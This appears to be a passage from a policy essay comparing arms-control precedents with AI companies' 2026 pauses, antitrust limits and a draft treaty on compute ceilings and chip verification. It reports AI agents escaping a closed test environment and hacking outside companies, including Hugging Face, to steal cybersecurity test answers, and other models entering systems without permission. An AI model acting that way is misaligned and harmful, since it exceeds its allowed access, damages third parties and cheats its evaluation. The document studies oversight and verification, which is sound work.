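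If inspections revealed only cheating, the 60 per cent ceiling would disappear. Coe and Vaynman show that some deal would then always be possible, however tempting the weapon. This is surprising because people usually blame the failure of arms control on mistrust or on how much a state could gain from the weapon.

Their most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but obstructed inspectors anyway. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal a laboratory. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Thorough inspection might therefore have led to Saddam's death. American officials took his resistance as a sign of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

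Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without any inspectors, since a ship that took years to build in an open yard was hard to hide. They reached no such agreement on armies or aircraft. Britain resisted the inspections such an agreement would have required, partly because they would have revealed how few supplies it had. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union found a way to check for banned medium-range missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones. A sensor at a factory gate could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type.

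The Baruch Plan fits this argument. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring thorough enough for the Americans would have seemed safe to Stalin, who feared that inspectors would locate targets for a preventive attack. The nuclear treaty fits too, because its routine inspections cover mostly civilian reactors and fuel plants. North Korea tolerated these for a time but refused when inspectors asked to see sites it called military. Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, writes that monitoring is harder to reconcile with security when a country has only a small nuclear force, presumably because an enemy that learned where the weapons were might destroy them all.

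The germ weapons treaty is a harder test. Neither satellites nor spies could reliably monitor germ weapons, so the model predicts no effective deal, yet governments signed a treaty. Coe and Vaynman could reply that a deal in their sense requires compliance, and the Soviet Union did not comply. The case therefore supports their claim about what makes limits hold, but it also shows that governments will sometimes sign limits they cannot check. The United States gave up little by signing without inspection, because it had already renounced germ weapons in 1969 and thought they had little military use.

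Coe and Vaynman's explanation is weaker where the danger of inspection is a matter of opinion. Soviet factories had changed little by the 1980s, but a new leadership accepted missile inspections, partly because it decided that its generals had been protecting incompetence rather than vital secrets. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), summarised by New Books Network, Vaynman herself argues that uncertainty caused by domestic political change can make arms control possible. If so, better sensors may achieve little until a government wants an agreement. The model also includes only two states, so it offers little guidance on Khan, a supplier whom neither side in a negotiation represented.

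### Which conditions helped

The table separates five conditions that might have made enforcement easier. The judgments are approximate.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce materials | Yes, enriched uranium or plutonium | No, microbes multiply | No, common industrial chemicals |
| Visible activity | Reactors are easy to see, centrifuge plants less so | Very little | Factories can hide, but the gas cannot |
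| Substitutes | Allied protection for some countries | Other weapons | Yes, at moderate cost |
| Few suppliers | Yes, until Khan's network | No | Yes, a small number of chemical companies |
| Powerful sponsors | The United States and the Soviet Union | The same two, though one cheated | The United States, later joined by Europe |

Inspectors can count scarce materials and locate visible facilities, but this doesn't make a country want to comply. Substitutes do, because the country then gives up less. The chemical company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, came to support controls when it expected to sell the replacements. Having few suppliers helps even against a country that refuses to sign, because exporters can deny it equipment. Sponsors matter most once someone breaks the rules, because only a powerful country can offer protection or make a credible threat.

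The Baruch Plan of 1946 failed, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gained almost every country as a member. Physical conditions alone do not explain these outcomes, since uranium was at least as hard to obtain in 1946 and the plants were just as conspicuous. One important difference is that the treaty required nothing immediate of the countries strong enough to enforce it. That made it easier to adopt, but it left the largest arsenals outside the prohibition and gave other members a lasting grievance.

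These regimes were better at discouraging hesitant countries than determined ones. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their nuclear weapons programs under pressure from the United States, an ally they needed. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea accepted the consequences of going ahead, and nobody was willing to fight a war to stop them. CFC producers were easier to deal with because they wanted only profit and could earn most of it legally.

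These cases don't establish the pattern as a general law. Five conditions, each either present or absent, can combine in thirty-two ways, and only a few of those combinations have occurred. The conditions also tend to occur together. A technology that needs rare materials usually needs large plants and has few suppliers, so nobody can tell how much each condition contributed. The cases aren't independent either, because the same two superpowers sponsored most of them. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the struggle over international control as a single observation, whose outcome one large shock might have changed, and recommend studying how decisions were made instead of drawing lessons from the result.

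Even a treaty's results can be misleading. A historian writing in 1978, before anthrax escaped at Sverdlovsk, would probably have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a success.

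## Observed conduct of AI companies and governments under competition

Leading AI companies have argued about slowing down since 2023, and in the second half of 2026 two of them briefly paused some of their work. Their record is observational evidence because nobody can rerun these years with different rivals. The companies themselves also supply most of the facts. A company gives up almost nothing by making a public statement, and it can rewrite a promise before having to sacrifice anything to keep it. Actions that take time or money deserve more weight, although a company may have other reasons for them.

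### The 2023 letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's newest model. The signatories, who included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover every key developer. If the companies did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

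No leading laboratory announced a pause. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5, but he also criticised the letter calling for a pause. In May Google said it was training its Gemini models. In July Anthropic released Claude 2, and Musk launched an AI company, xAI.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone effectively, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a serious objection to the letter's timing, though Amodei heads a company that would have had to pause.

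Anthropic had already held back once on its own. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, Amodei said the company had delayed releasing the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Claude followed in March 2023. The delay probably cost Anthropic a great deal of business, and it did not keep the public from getting a powerful chatbot.

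### Promises that depend on rivals

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. It would loosen this commitment only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 the company widened this exception. It might now lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the danger.

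In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its general pledge to pause development unilaterally. It argued that if careful developers paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It kept a narrower promise to delay development as needed when it has a significant lead, until either it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or the lead is gone. Its position would then resemble that of the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model, who has room to slow down until a rival catches up.

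OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

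Each clause is reasonable for a company that expects its rivals to go ahead. But together they create a new weakness, because one careless release could give several companies grounds to relax their commitments at once. Each company also decides for itself whether the conditions for doing so have been met. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines for breaches. But the companies write these frameworks and can revise them, so the law can hold a company only to the current version.

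### Calls to slow down in 2026

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, the head of its research institute, proposed that the leading companies find a coordinated way to pause. They were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*, they wanted laboratories to be able to check that rivals had slowed and that nobody was secretly using the slowdown to get ahead. Anthropic said it would expect to slow down if others verifiably did so. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes the argument that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that was missing.

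OpenAI had taken a different position the day before, arguing that democratic governments should make the rules and that no single company should decide the pace. Anthropic's offer was the kind of assurance that might stop a developer from racing out of fear. But nobody could check whether the offer's condition was met, so in June it did not commit the company to anything.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that several outside experts thought the episode might have reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's framework, at which the company had promised to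 pause development until it had better controls. OpenAI had not confirmed whether the episode reached that level.

A week later, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not yet ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

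Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls the signatories' position a prisoner's dilemma because they cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no laboratory could slow down alone. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the quick objections, including that the companies were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. Each company can stop its own work, but not its rivals'. The statement is good evidence that fear of the technology had spread to the people building it, but weak evidence that they would slow down, because signing it required nobody to give up anything.

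Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. Amodei gives two reasons for his change of mind. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and a swarm of agents as badly aligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might within 6 to 12 months be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
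2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally, while the other two were proposals. *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026) records that Altman and Musk quickly endorsed the essay, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it more cautiously, and the White House pushed back.

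Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies would take adequate time to make their models safe and that outsiders would confirm it, not that training would stop. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines pacing more strictly, as controlling when anyone in a given jurisdiction develops AI above a specified level of capability. An inspector could in principle check whether a developer had kept to a set date, but whether a company has taken "adequate time" depends far more on who is judging.

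Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that an industry can restrain itself. He notes that Amodei was worried enough to write his essay but not to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Amodei had compared his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. He is right that evaluators can verify but not enforce, though their work can still be useful to outsiders. In November METR, a non-profit evaluator, reached a finding that was awkward for Anthropic, which was calling for a slowdown. After reviewing the company's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest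 AI model over safety concerns* (2026)).

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose name uses the term he had just ordered federal agencies to adopt in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

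The signatories agreed on four layers of control for frontier models. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure the models do not hack into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, an outside auditor should check them independently, and a board committee should oversee all of it. They also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards.

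The accord created no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. A company could also satisfy all four layers of controls while developing AI as fast as it liked. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

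The government had stronger means and had used them that summer. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict access to parts of it. The authority that the precautionary principle needs therefore exists within the United States, but in September the president chose not to make the companies' promises compulsory.

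### The pauses that took place

Altman said in July that the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training. The table lists later cases of restraint in 2026 that were planned for longer or are better documented.

| Company and date | What it held back | Reason or background | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks, announced 18 August | Some reinforcement learning | Four weeks after it disclosed the Hugging Face breach | Its other training |
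| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access | Product launches |
| Anthropic, November until at least January | Pretraining of its next model | To improve security and alignment; no incident | Smaller-scale research |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | General release of new frontier models | Filters against misuse needed improvement | Sales of existing models |
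| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research for 14 days | An experiment in limiting self-improvement | Other uses of the model |

The August pause covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves through trial, error and reward. Axios reported it in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026). OpenAI described the September pause, and the changes it made before and after restarting, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds.

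OpenAI's September pause followed a containment failure, and a company has its own reasons to stop work it cannot contain, whatever its rivals do. The pause was also narrow, because while it was still in force, OpenAI announced products designed to make AI more persistent and independent at its annual developer conference on 29 September. The same day, according to Basu, Altman said OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay may have been costly, although the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

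Anthropic's delay is more unusual because no accident forced it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but says the industry must slow down enough to proceed safely. The company postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. According to a passage printed in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the delay was meant to improve alignment and better protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said he would extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory.

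He considers six weeks substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is less impressive given the acceleration that METR measured. If Anthropic stopped all progress for six weeks and worked at twice its earlier speed for the other 46, it would still advance as far in a year as it once did in 92 weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, points out that research and development in fact continued, and he models the effect on dangerous capabilities as a matter of days.

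One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and needed its computers for later stages of training anyway. Nobody outside the company can easily rule this out. Another reader replied that an employee might expose the company if it faked such a public commitment. A third, Roger Dearnaley, noted that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which is harder to explain as routine scheduling.

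The paused releases may cost Anthropic more, because it earns money by selling access to its models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused them to let safety and security measures keep up with development. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the 14-day waiting period as a small first step towards a speed limit on self-improvement. The legislation Amodei proposes would start with 60 to 90 days.

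ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, eleven days after the company completed the largest initial public offering on record. One day's price change is poor evidence of its cause, but this rise counts against the claim that a public company cannot announce restraint without losing its shareholders' support.

### Whether one company can move the others

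A company that slows down alone may only change which company is in front. Dearnaley gives the example of a hypothetical company that thinks AI has an 80 per cent chance of turning out well if the company builds it quickly itself, and a 60 per cent chance if a rival does. By its own estimate, stopping alone would lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points.

The calculation assumes that rivals ignore what the company does. If its stopping might instead lead to a general slowdown, in which the chance of success would be 95 per cent, the company should stop when it puts the probability of that slowdown above 57 per cent. There is also reason to doubt the first two figures because, as in Tan's model, each competitor may consider itself the safer one.

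Amodei thinks companies influence one another through what he calls a race to the top. Anthropic has hired many people who were attracted by one of its responsible practices. When they accept the job, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. After a few of these conversations, he says, the other companies become much more interested in it. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

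The spread of outside evaluation offers some support for the idea that companies follow a competitor's precautions. Anthropic promised embedded evaluators on 12 September, and seventeen days later five other companies agreed that outside auditors or evaluators should assess their controls. However, the agreement did not require employee-level access, and the recent hacking incidents gave the companies a reason to accept audits whether or not Anthropic had gone first. Restraint on speed has spread less. OpenAI paused before Anthropic did, for its own reasons, and no company is known to have matched Anthropic's delay in the few days after it became public, though that is too short a time to show whether any will.

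Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead the race to the top, and so encourages others to do both. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He adds that the strategy still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in front, which weakens the case for taking the lead.

Incidents may encourage cooperation more than setting an example does. A breach at one company can make customers distrust all of them and bring new regulation on the whole industry. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases of its models entering outside systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own. These disclosures led directly to the accord's provision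 against hacking. But alarm does not always lead to restraint. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

### Antitrust law and the charge of protecting incumbents

Antitrust law may prevent AI companies from agreeing to slow down, even if they trust one another. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade, and American courts generally condemn a deal between competitors to limit output, whatever the reasons for it. An agreement among AI companies to postpone their next models could closely resemble such a deal. Amodei concedes that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

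Public safety is not an automatic defence to an antitrust charge. In 1978 an association of engineers told the US Supreme Court that its members were right to refuse to bid against one another because competitive bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court rejected the argument, holding that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and that only Congress could make an exception.

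Governments have also acted against companies that agreed to slow their research. In 1969 American carmakers settled a case in which the Justice Department accused them of conspiring to delay devices that reduce smog. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. In both cases the alleged agreement held back a technology that protects the public. A pause in frontier AI would be meant to protect the public, but companies that agreed to one would risk a court rejecting that distinction.

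Companies have several legally safer options. A company can slow down on its own, as Anthropic did. Competitors can jointly ask the government to regulate them, as the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" did in part. They can usually agree on safety standards too, because courts weigh the benefits of a standard against any harm to competition. Conditional offers, in which a company says what it would do if its rivals followed, are riskier. The Federal Trade Commission has accused companies of using such remarks in public to invite collusion, though those cases concerned prices.

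*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, describes a scheme in which a developer pauses certain work whenever its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities and notifies other developers, which pause related work until adequate precautions are in place. In the weakest version, pausing is voluntary and relies on public pressure. In other versions, the developers make an agreement, share a single auditor or obey a law. The voluntary version avoids most antitrust trouble because each company decides for itself, but it does not stop a company that ignores the pressure. The legal requirement covers that company and makes a private agreement unnecessary.

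Critics suspect that established companies want an antitrust exemption for their own benefit. *dario, please!* (2026), a post on the blog POP RDI; RET;, accuses Amodei of seeking an antitrust exemption for the leading laboratories and limits on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Amodei does write that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", an aim one would expect of an incumbent.

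The charge is much stronger against some measures than others. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier delays the leaders and lets smaller companies catch up. Limits on open-weight models mainly restrict the followers, as would an agreement letting the current leaders approve newcomers. A government could reduce the danger by exempting only specified delays from antitrust law, for a limited period and under its own supervision. The president's signature on the September accord did not provide an exemption, and private parties can sue for three times their losses.

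### Contacts between the United States and China

American companies also say they cannot slow down much because of China. Amodei estimates that their models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and he rejects a halt partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first.

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI accidents. In September 2026, when Trump hosted a Chinese state visit, the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline might keep one government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack. It would not limit AI development in either country or let either inspect the other. An earlier contact, in November 2024, was similarly narrow. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use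 nuclear weapons.

In its published positions, China supports international rules on AI but opposes being held back. The government's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for keeping AI under human control and testing systems according to their level of risk. It also opposed exclusive groups and technological barriers that obstruct other countries' development of AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, and the government published an action plan that called for both safety and wider access to AI. Neither the initiative nor the action plan commits China to developing AI more slowly.

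Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping the export controls that limit China's access to advanced chips. A Chinese official could object, much as Soviet officials did to the Baruch Plan, that China would be accepting limits while its rival kept its advantage. Amodei could reply that the controls give China a reason to bargain.

Lifland thinks the order should be different. He and his colleagues expect that making AI safe will take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead, so restraint by one country would not be enough. They would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. They would have it resume only if the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

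Under the proposal, the United States would give up part of its lead to find out whether China is a frightened developer or a determined one. The pauses of 2026 did not test this fairly because they lasted from under two weeks to a few months, covered only part of each company's work, and gave Chinese officials no independent way to check that anything had stopped.

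## Technical studies and simulations of enforced limits on AI

A government-enforced limit would need the independent checks that the companies' pauses in 2026 lacked. Governments would also have to say exactly what they forbid, find the machines capable of it, and stop anyone who broke the rule or refused to accept it.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, drafted a treaty meant to do all of this. They want governments to keep anyone from building superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to make it safe. That might take decades. They conceded in November 2025 that the political will for such a treaty did not exist.

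### What the law would forbid

The draft legally defines a superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not apply this definition in time, because nobody can reliably predict an AI's abilities before it is trained. Scher and colleagues therefore limit the number of floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that a chip performs, in a training run.

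| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No permission needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Forbidden |

The ceiling was low even in 2025, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had taken about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. People could keep using existing models, and officials could make exceptions for projects such as self-driving cars. But any unauthorised work beyond the limits would legally count as an attempt to build superintelligence. This is the strong version of the precautionary principle, under which developers need approval before they proceed, as a pesticide company needs a licence.

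A ceiling on calculation weakens as researchers find more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If a model takes C operations to train today, an equally capable one will take, after t years,

C / 3^t

At that rate, in a little over four years, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take fewer than 10^22, and a developer could then train it without telling anyone. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

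The draft therefore also restricts research. Members would have to stop work on better general training methods, more efficient AI chips, and ways of training AI outside monitored sites. They could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep the ceiling meaningful.

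Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to disclose how they divide their compute and an independent auditor to verify the figures. They would then cap the share used to make AI more capable, for example at 15 per cent. In their sample disclosure, the company uses 64 per cent of its compute for this. Amodei puts more weight on letting the government block models whose safety measures have not kept up with their capabilities.

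An auditor can measure a share of compute more easily than the safety of a model, though companies would argue over which experiments count as capabilities research. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, and warns that policymakers may adopt a flawed version if nobody prepares a better one.

### Finding the chips

Advanced AI depends on specialised chips from very few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre.

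The chips already in use are harder to find. Members would have to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Authorities would compare owners' declarations with sales records, electricity use and satellite images, then send inspectors to suspicious sites. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips is hard to hide because it uses as much power as a small city. Scher and colleagues think sites with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find too, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find.

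The table gives their estimates of how quickly clusters of different sizes could complete a training run, and when authorities would register them.

| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to reach 10^22 operations | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
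| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

Authorities would register all but the largest clusters at about the time each could first finish a forbidden run, which leaves little room for delay. The draft sets a stricter deadline, giving members 120 days to declare everything above the sixteen-chip limit. Scher and colleagues also estimate that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. With that much uncertainty, an American inspector would struggle to tell whether a Chinese declaration was complete, even if Chinese officials believed it was.

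### Checking how owners use the chips

A declared data centre can run permitted models or train forbidden ones. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine how one government could tell which another government was doing. They assume that a cheating government might spend billions of dollars on deceiving inspectors. Methods that fail against such a government may still work well against a company.

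One approach is chip accounting, in which a data centre records what every chip does and inspectors check the records to show that too little chip time remains unexplained for a forbidden run. A site with 10,000 H100s provides 7.2 million hours of chip time in a 30-day month. On the treaty authors' figures, a training run of 10^24 operations takes about 281,000 hours, or 3.9 per cent of that. Inspectors would therefore have to account for more than 96 per cent of the site's chip time to rule out a single forbidden run that month. If training became three times as efficient, they would have to account for almost 99 per cent to rule out training an equally capable model.

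Inspectors could test the records by repeating samples of the work in another data centre and comparing the results. But this requires access to the code, which may be among a government's most valuable secrets, and a facility that both sides trust not to leak it. External sensors, such as power meters, reveal much less, and they are easy to fool unless inspectors have first seen the code and recorded what permitted work looks like.

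Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while answering a question in text requires far less traffic. A data centre could divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else. Inspectors would check the cables and watch them with cameras, without seeing any code. But the restriction might prevent legitimate work with images and video, and a change in training methods could make it ineffective.

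Governments could also build the monitoring into the hardware. A chip could prove roughly where it is by replying to signals from servers in known places. If a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal cannot travel faster than light. A more ambitious design places a secure processor beside each AI chip, inside a box that disables the chip if anyone tampers with the box. The processor could record the chip's work or block it from joining a large training run. Each side would first need to be satisfied that the other had not hidden a way around the controls.

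The table summarises the main methods. The lead times date from November 2024.

| Method | What it can detect | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips | Who owns which chips, and where | Owners may leave some out | Under 1 year |
| Inspections | Missing or extra chips at a known site | Cannot cover unknown sites | Under 1 year |
| Satellite images | Large data centres and power lines | Rarely distinguish AI from other computing | Under 1 year |
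| Location signals | A chip's approximate position | A stolen digital key could fake it | 2–4 years |
| Limits on connections | Changes that would allow large-scale training | May block some permitted uses | Mostly existing technology |
| Secure processor beside the chip | What the chip is doing | Both sides must trust the design | 1–2 years to develop, about 1 more to produce and install |
| Repeating samples of work | False records of use | Needs a facility both sides trust | Needs early development |
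| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden sites, secret research, false records | Depends on someone speaking | Usable now, with strong precedent |

Some of those lead times would have ended by now if governments had started work in 2024. In late 2025, however, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on secure hardware and still expected it to take two to five years. Until then, a treaty would depend on having inspectors on site.

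Human sources have the widest reach, because a large secret project needs researchers, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might talk. The treaty proposal estimates that about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies and that only hundreds are critical to the most advanced models. Under the proposal, officials would interview these people, track changes in their employment, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Such measures might have exposed Biopreparat, the Soviet germ-weapons organisation, sooner than 1989. They would be less effective against a small team working on a new approach with ordinary computers.

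All these methods are better at detecting the training of a new model than the misuse of an existing one. Scher and colleagues considered this weakness tolerable in 2025 because it was not obvious that existing models could do much to advance AI research. By September 2026, Amodei had written that AI had sped up its own development. A treaty signed now would probably also need to monitor how people use the strongest existing models, and Scher and colleagues warn that such controls would be more invasive.

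### What happens after a breach

The draft would put the United States and China in charge as the first members of an executive council, which would decide by consensus. A technical body would run the inspections and adjust the limits, subject to a veto by either country. If a member suspected another of cheating, it could ask for an explanation within five days and then request an inspection of a suspected site. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours.

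An inspection of this kind needs the council's unanimous approval, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Baruch tried to remove the same kind of veto from his atomic plan in 1946. Scher and colleagues partly compensate for this veto by letting both powers rely on their own intelligence agencies, and a refusal would itself be evidence. Still, the formal procedure would be weakest against the two countries most able to build superintelligence.

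Penalties begin with additional monitoring, loss of chips and sanctions. If these fail, any member with credible evidence could take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. That member would have to publish its reasons and stop once the danger ended, and the others would promise not to retaliate. The paper cites Stuxnet, a computer program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025. These are precedents for using force, but they are weaker evidence that force can end a programme permanently.

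The same actions would apply to countries that never joined. Members would normally refuse to sell these countries AI chips or chipmaking machines, while members could buy chips and use them under supervision. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions created a similar reason to join, and they worked on governments that wanted cheap refrigeration. But a state that expected superintelligence to give it lasting military superiority might accept a much greater loss of trade.

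A member could leave with twelve months' notice, compared with three for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which North Korea abandoned. It would have to give up or destroy its large chip clusters before leaving, and could still be attacked if it later tried to build superintelligence. A government might refuse to sign because the right to withdraw is so narrow. The paper also mentions stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips.

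Governments could accept all of this in stages. In a hypothetical sequence, the United States and China would first make a joint declaration, which could include a promise not to start AI cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals. In the second stage, they would set up secure communications, tell each other about large training runs, and exchange confidential information about data centres. In the third, they would test inspections and negotiate limits, and in the fourth, the full treaty would take effect. In later stages, the time gained would be used for safety research and, eventually, for building superintelligence safely. The AI hotline that the White House announced in September 2026 belongs near the start of this sequence.

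### Whether governments would accept it

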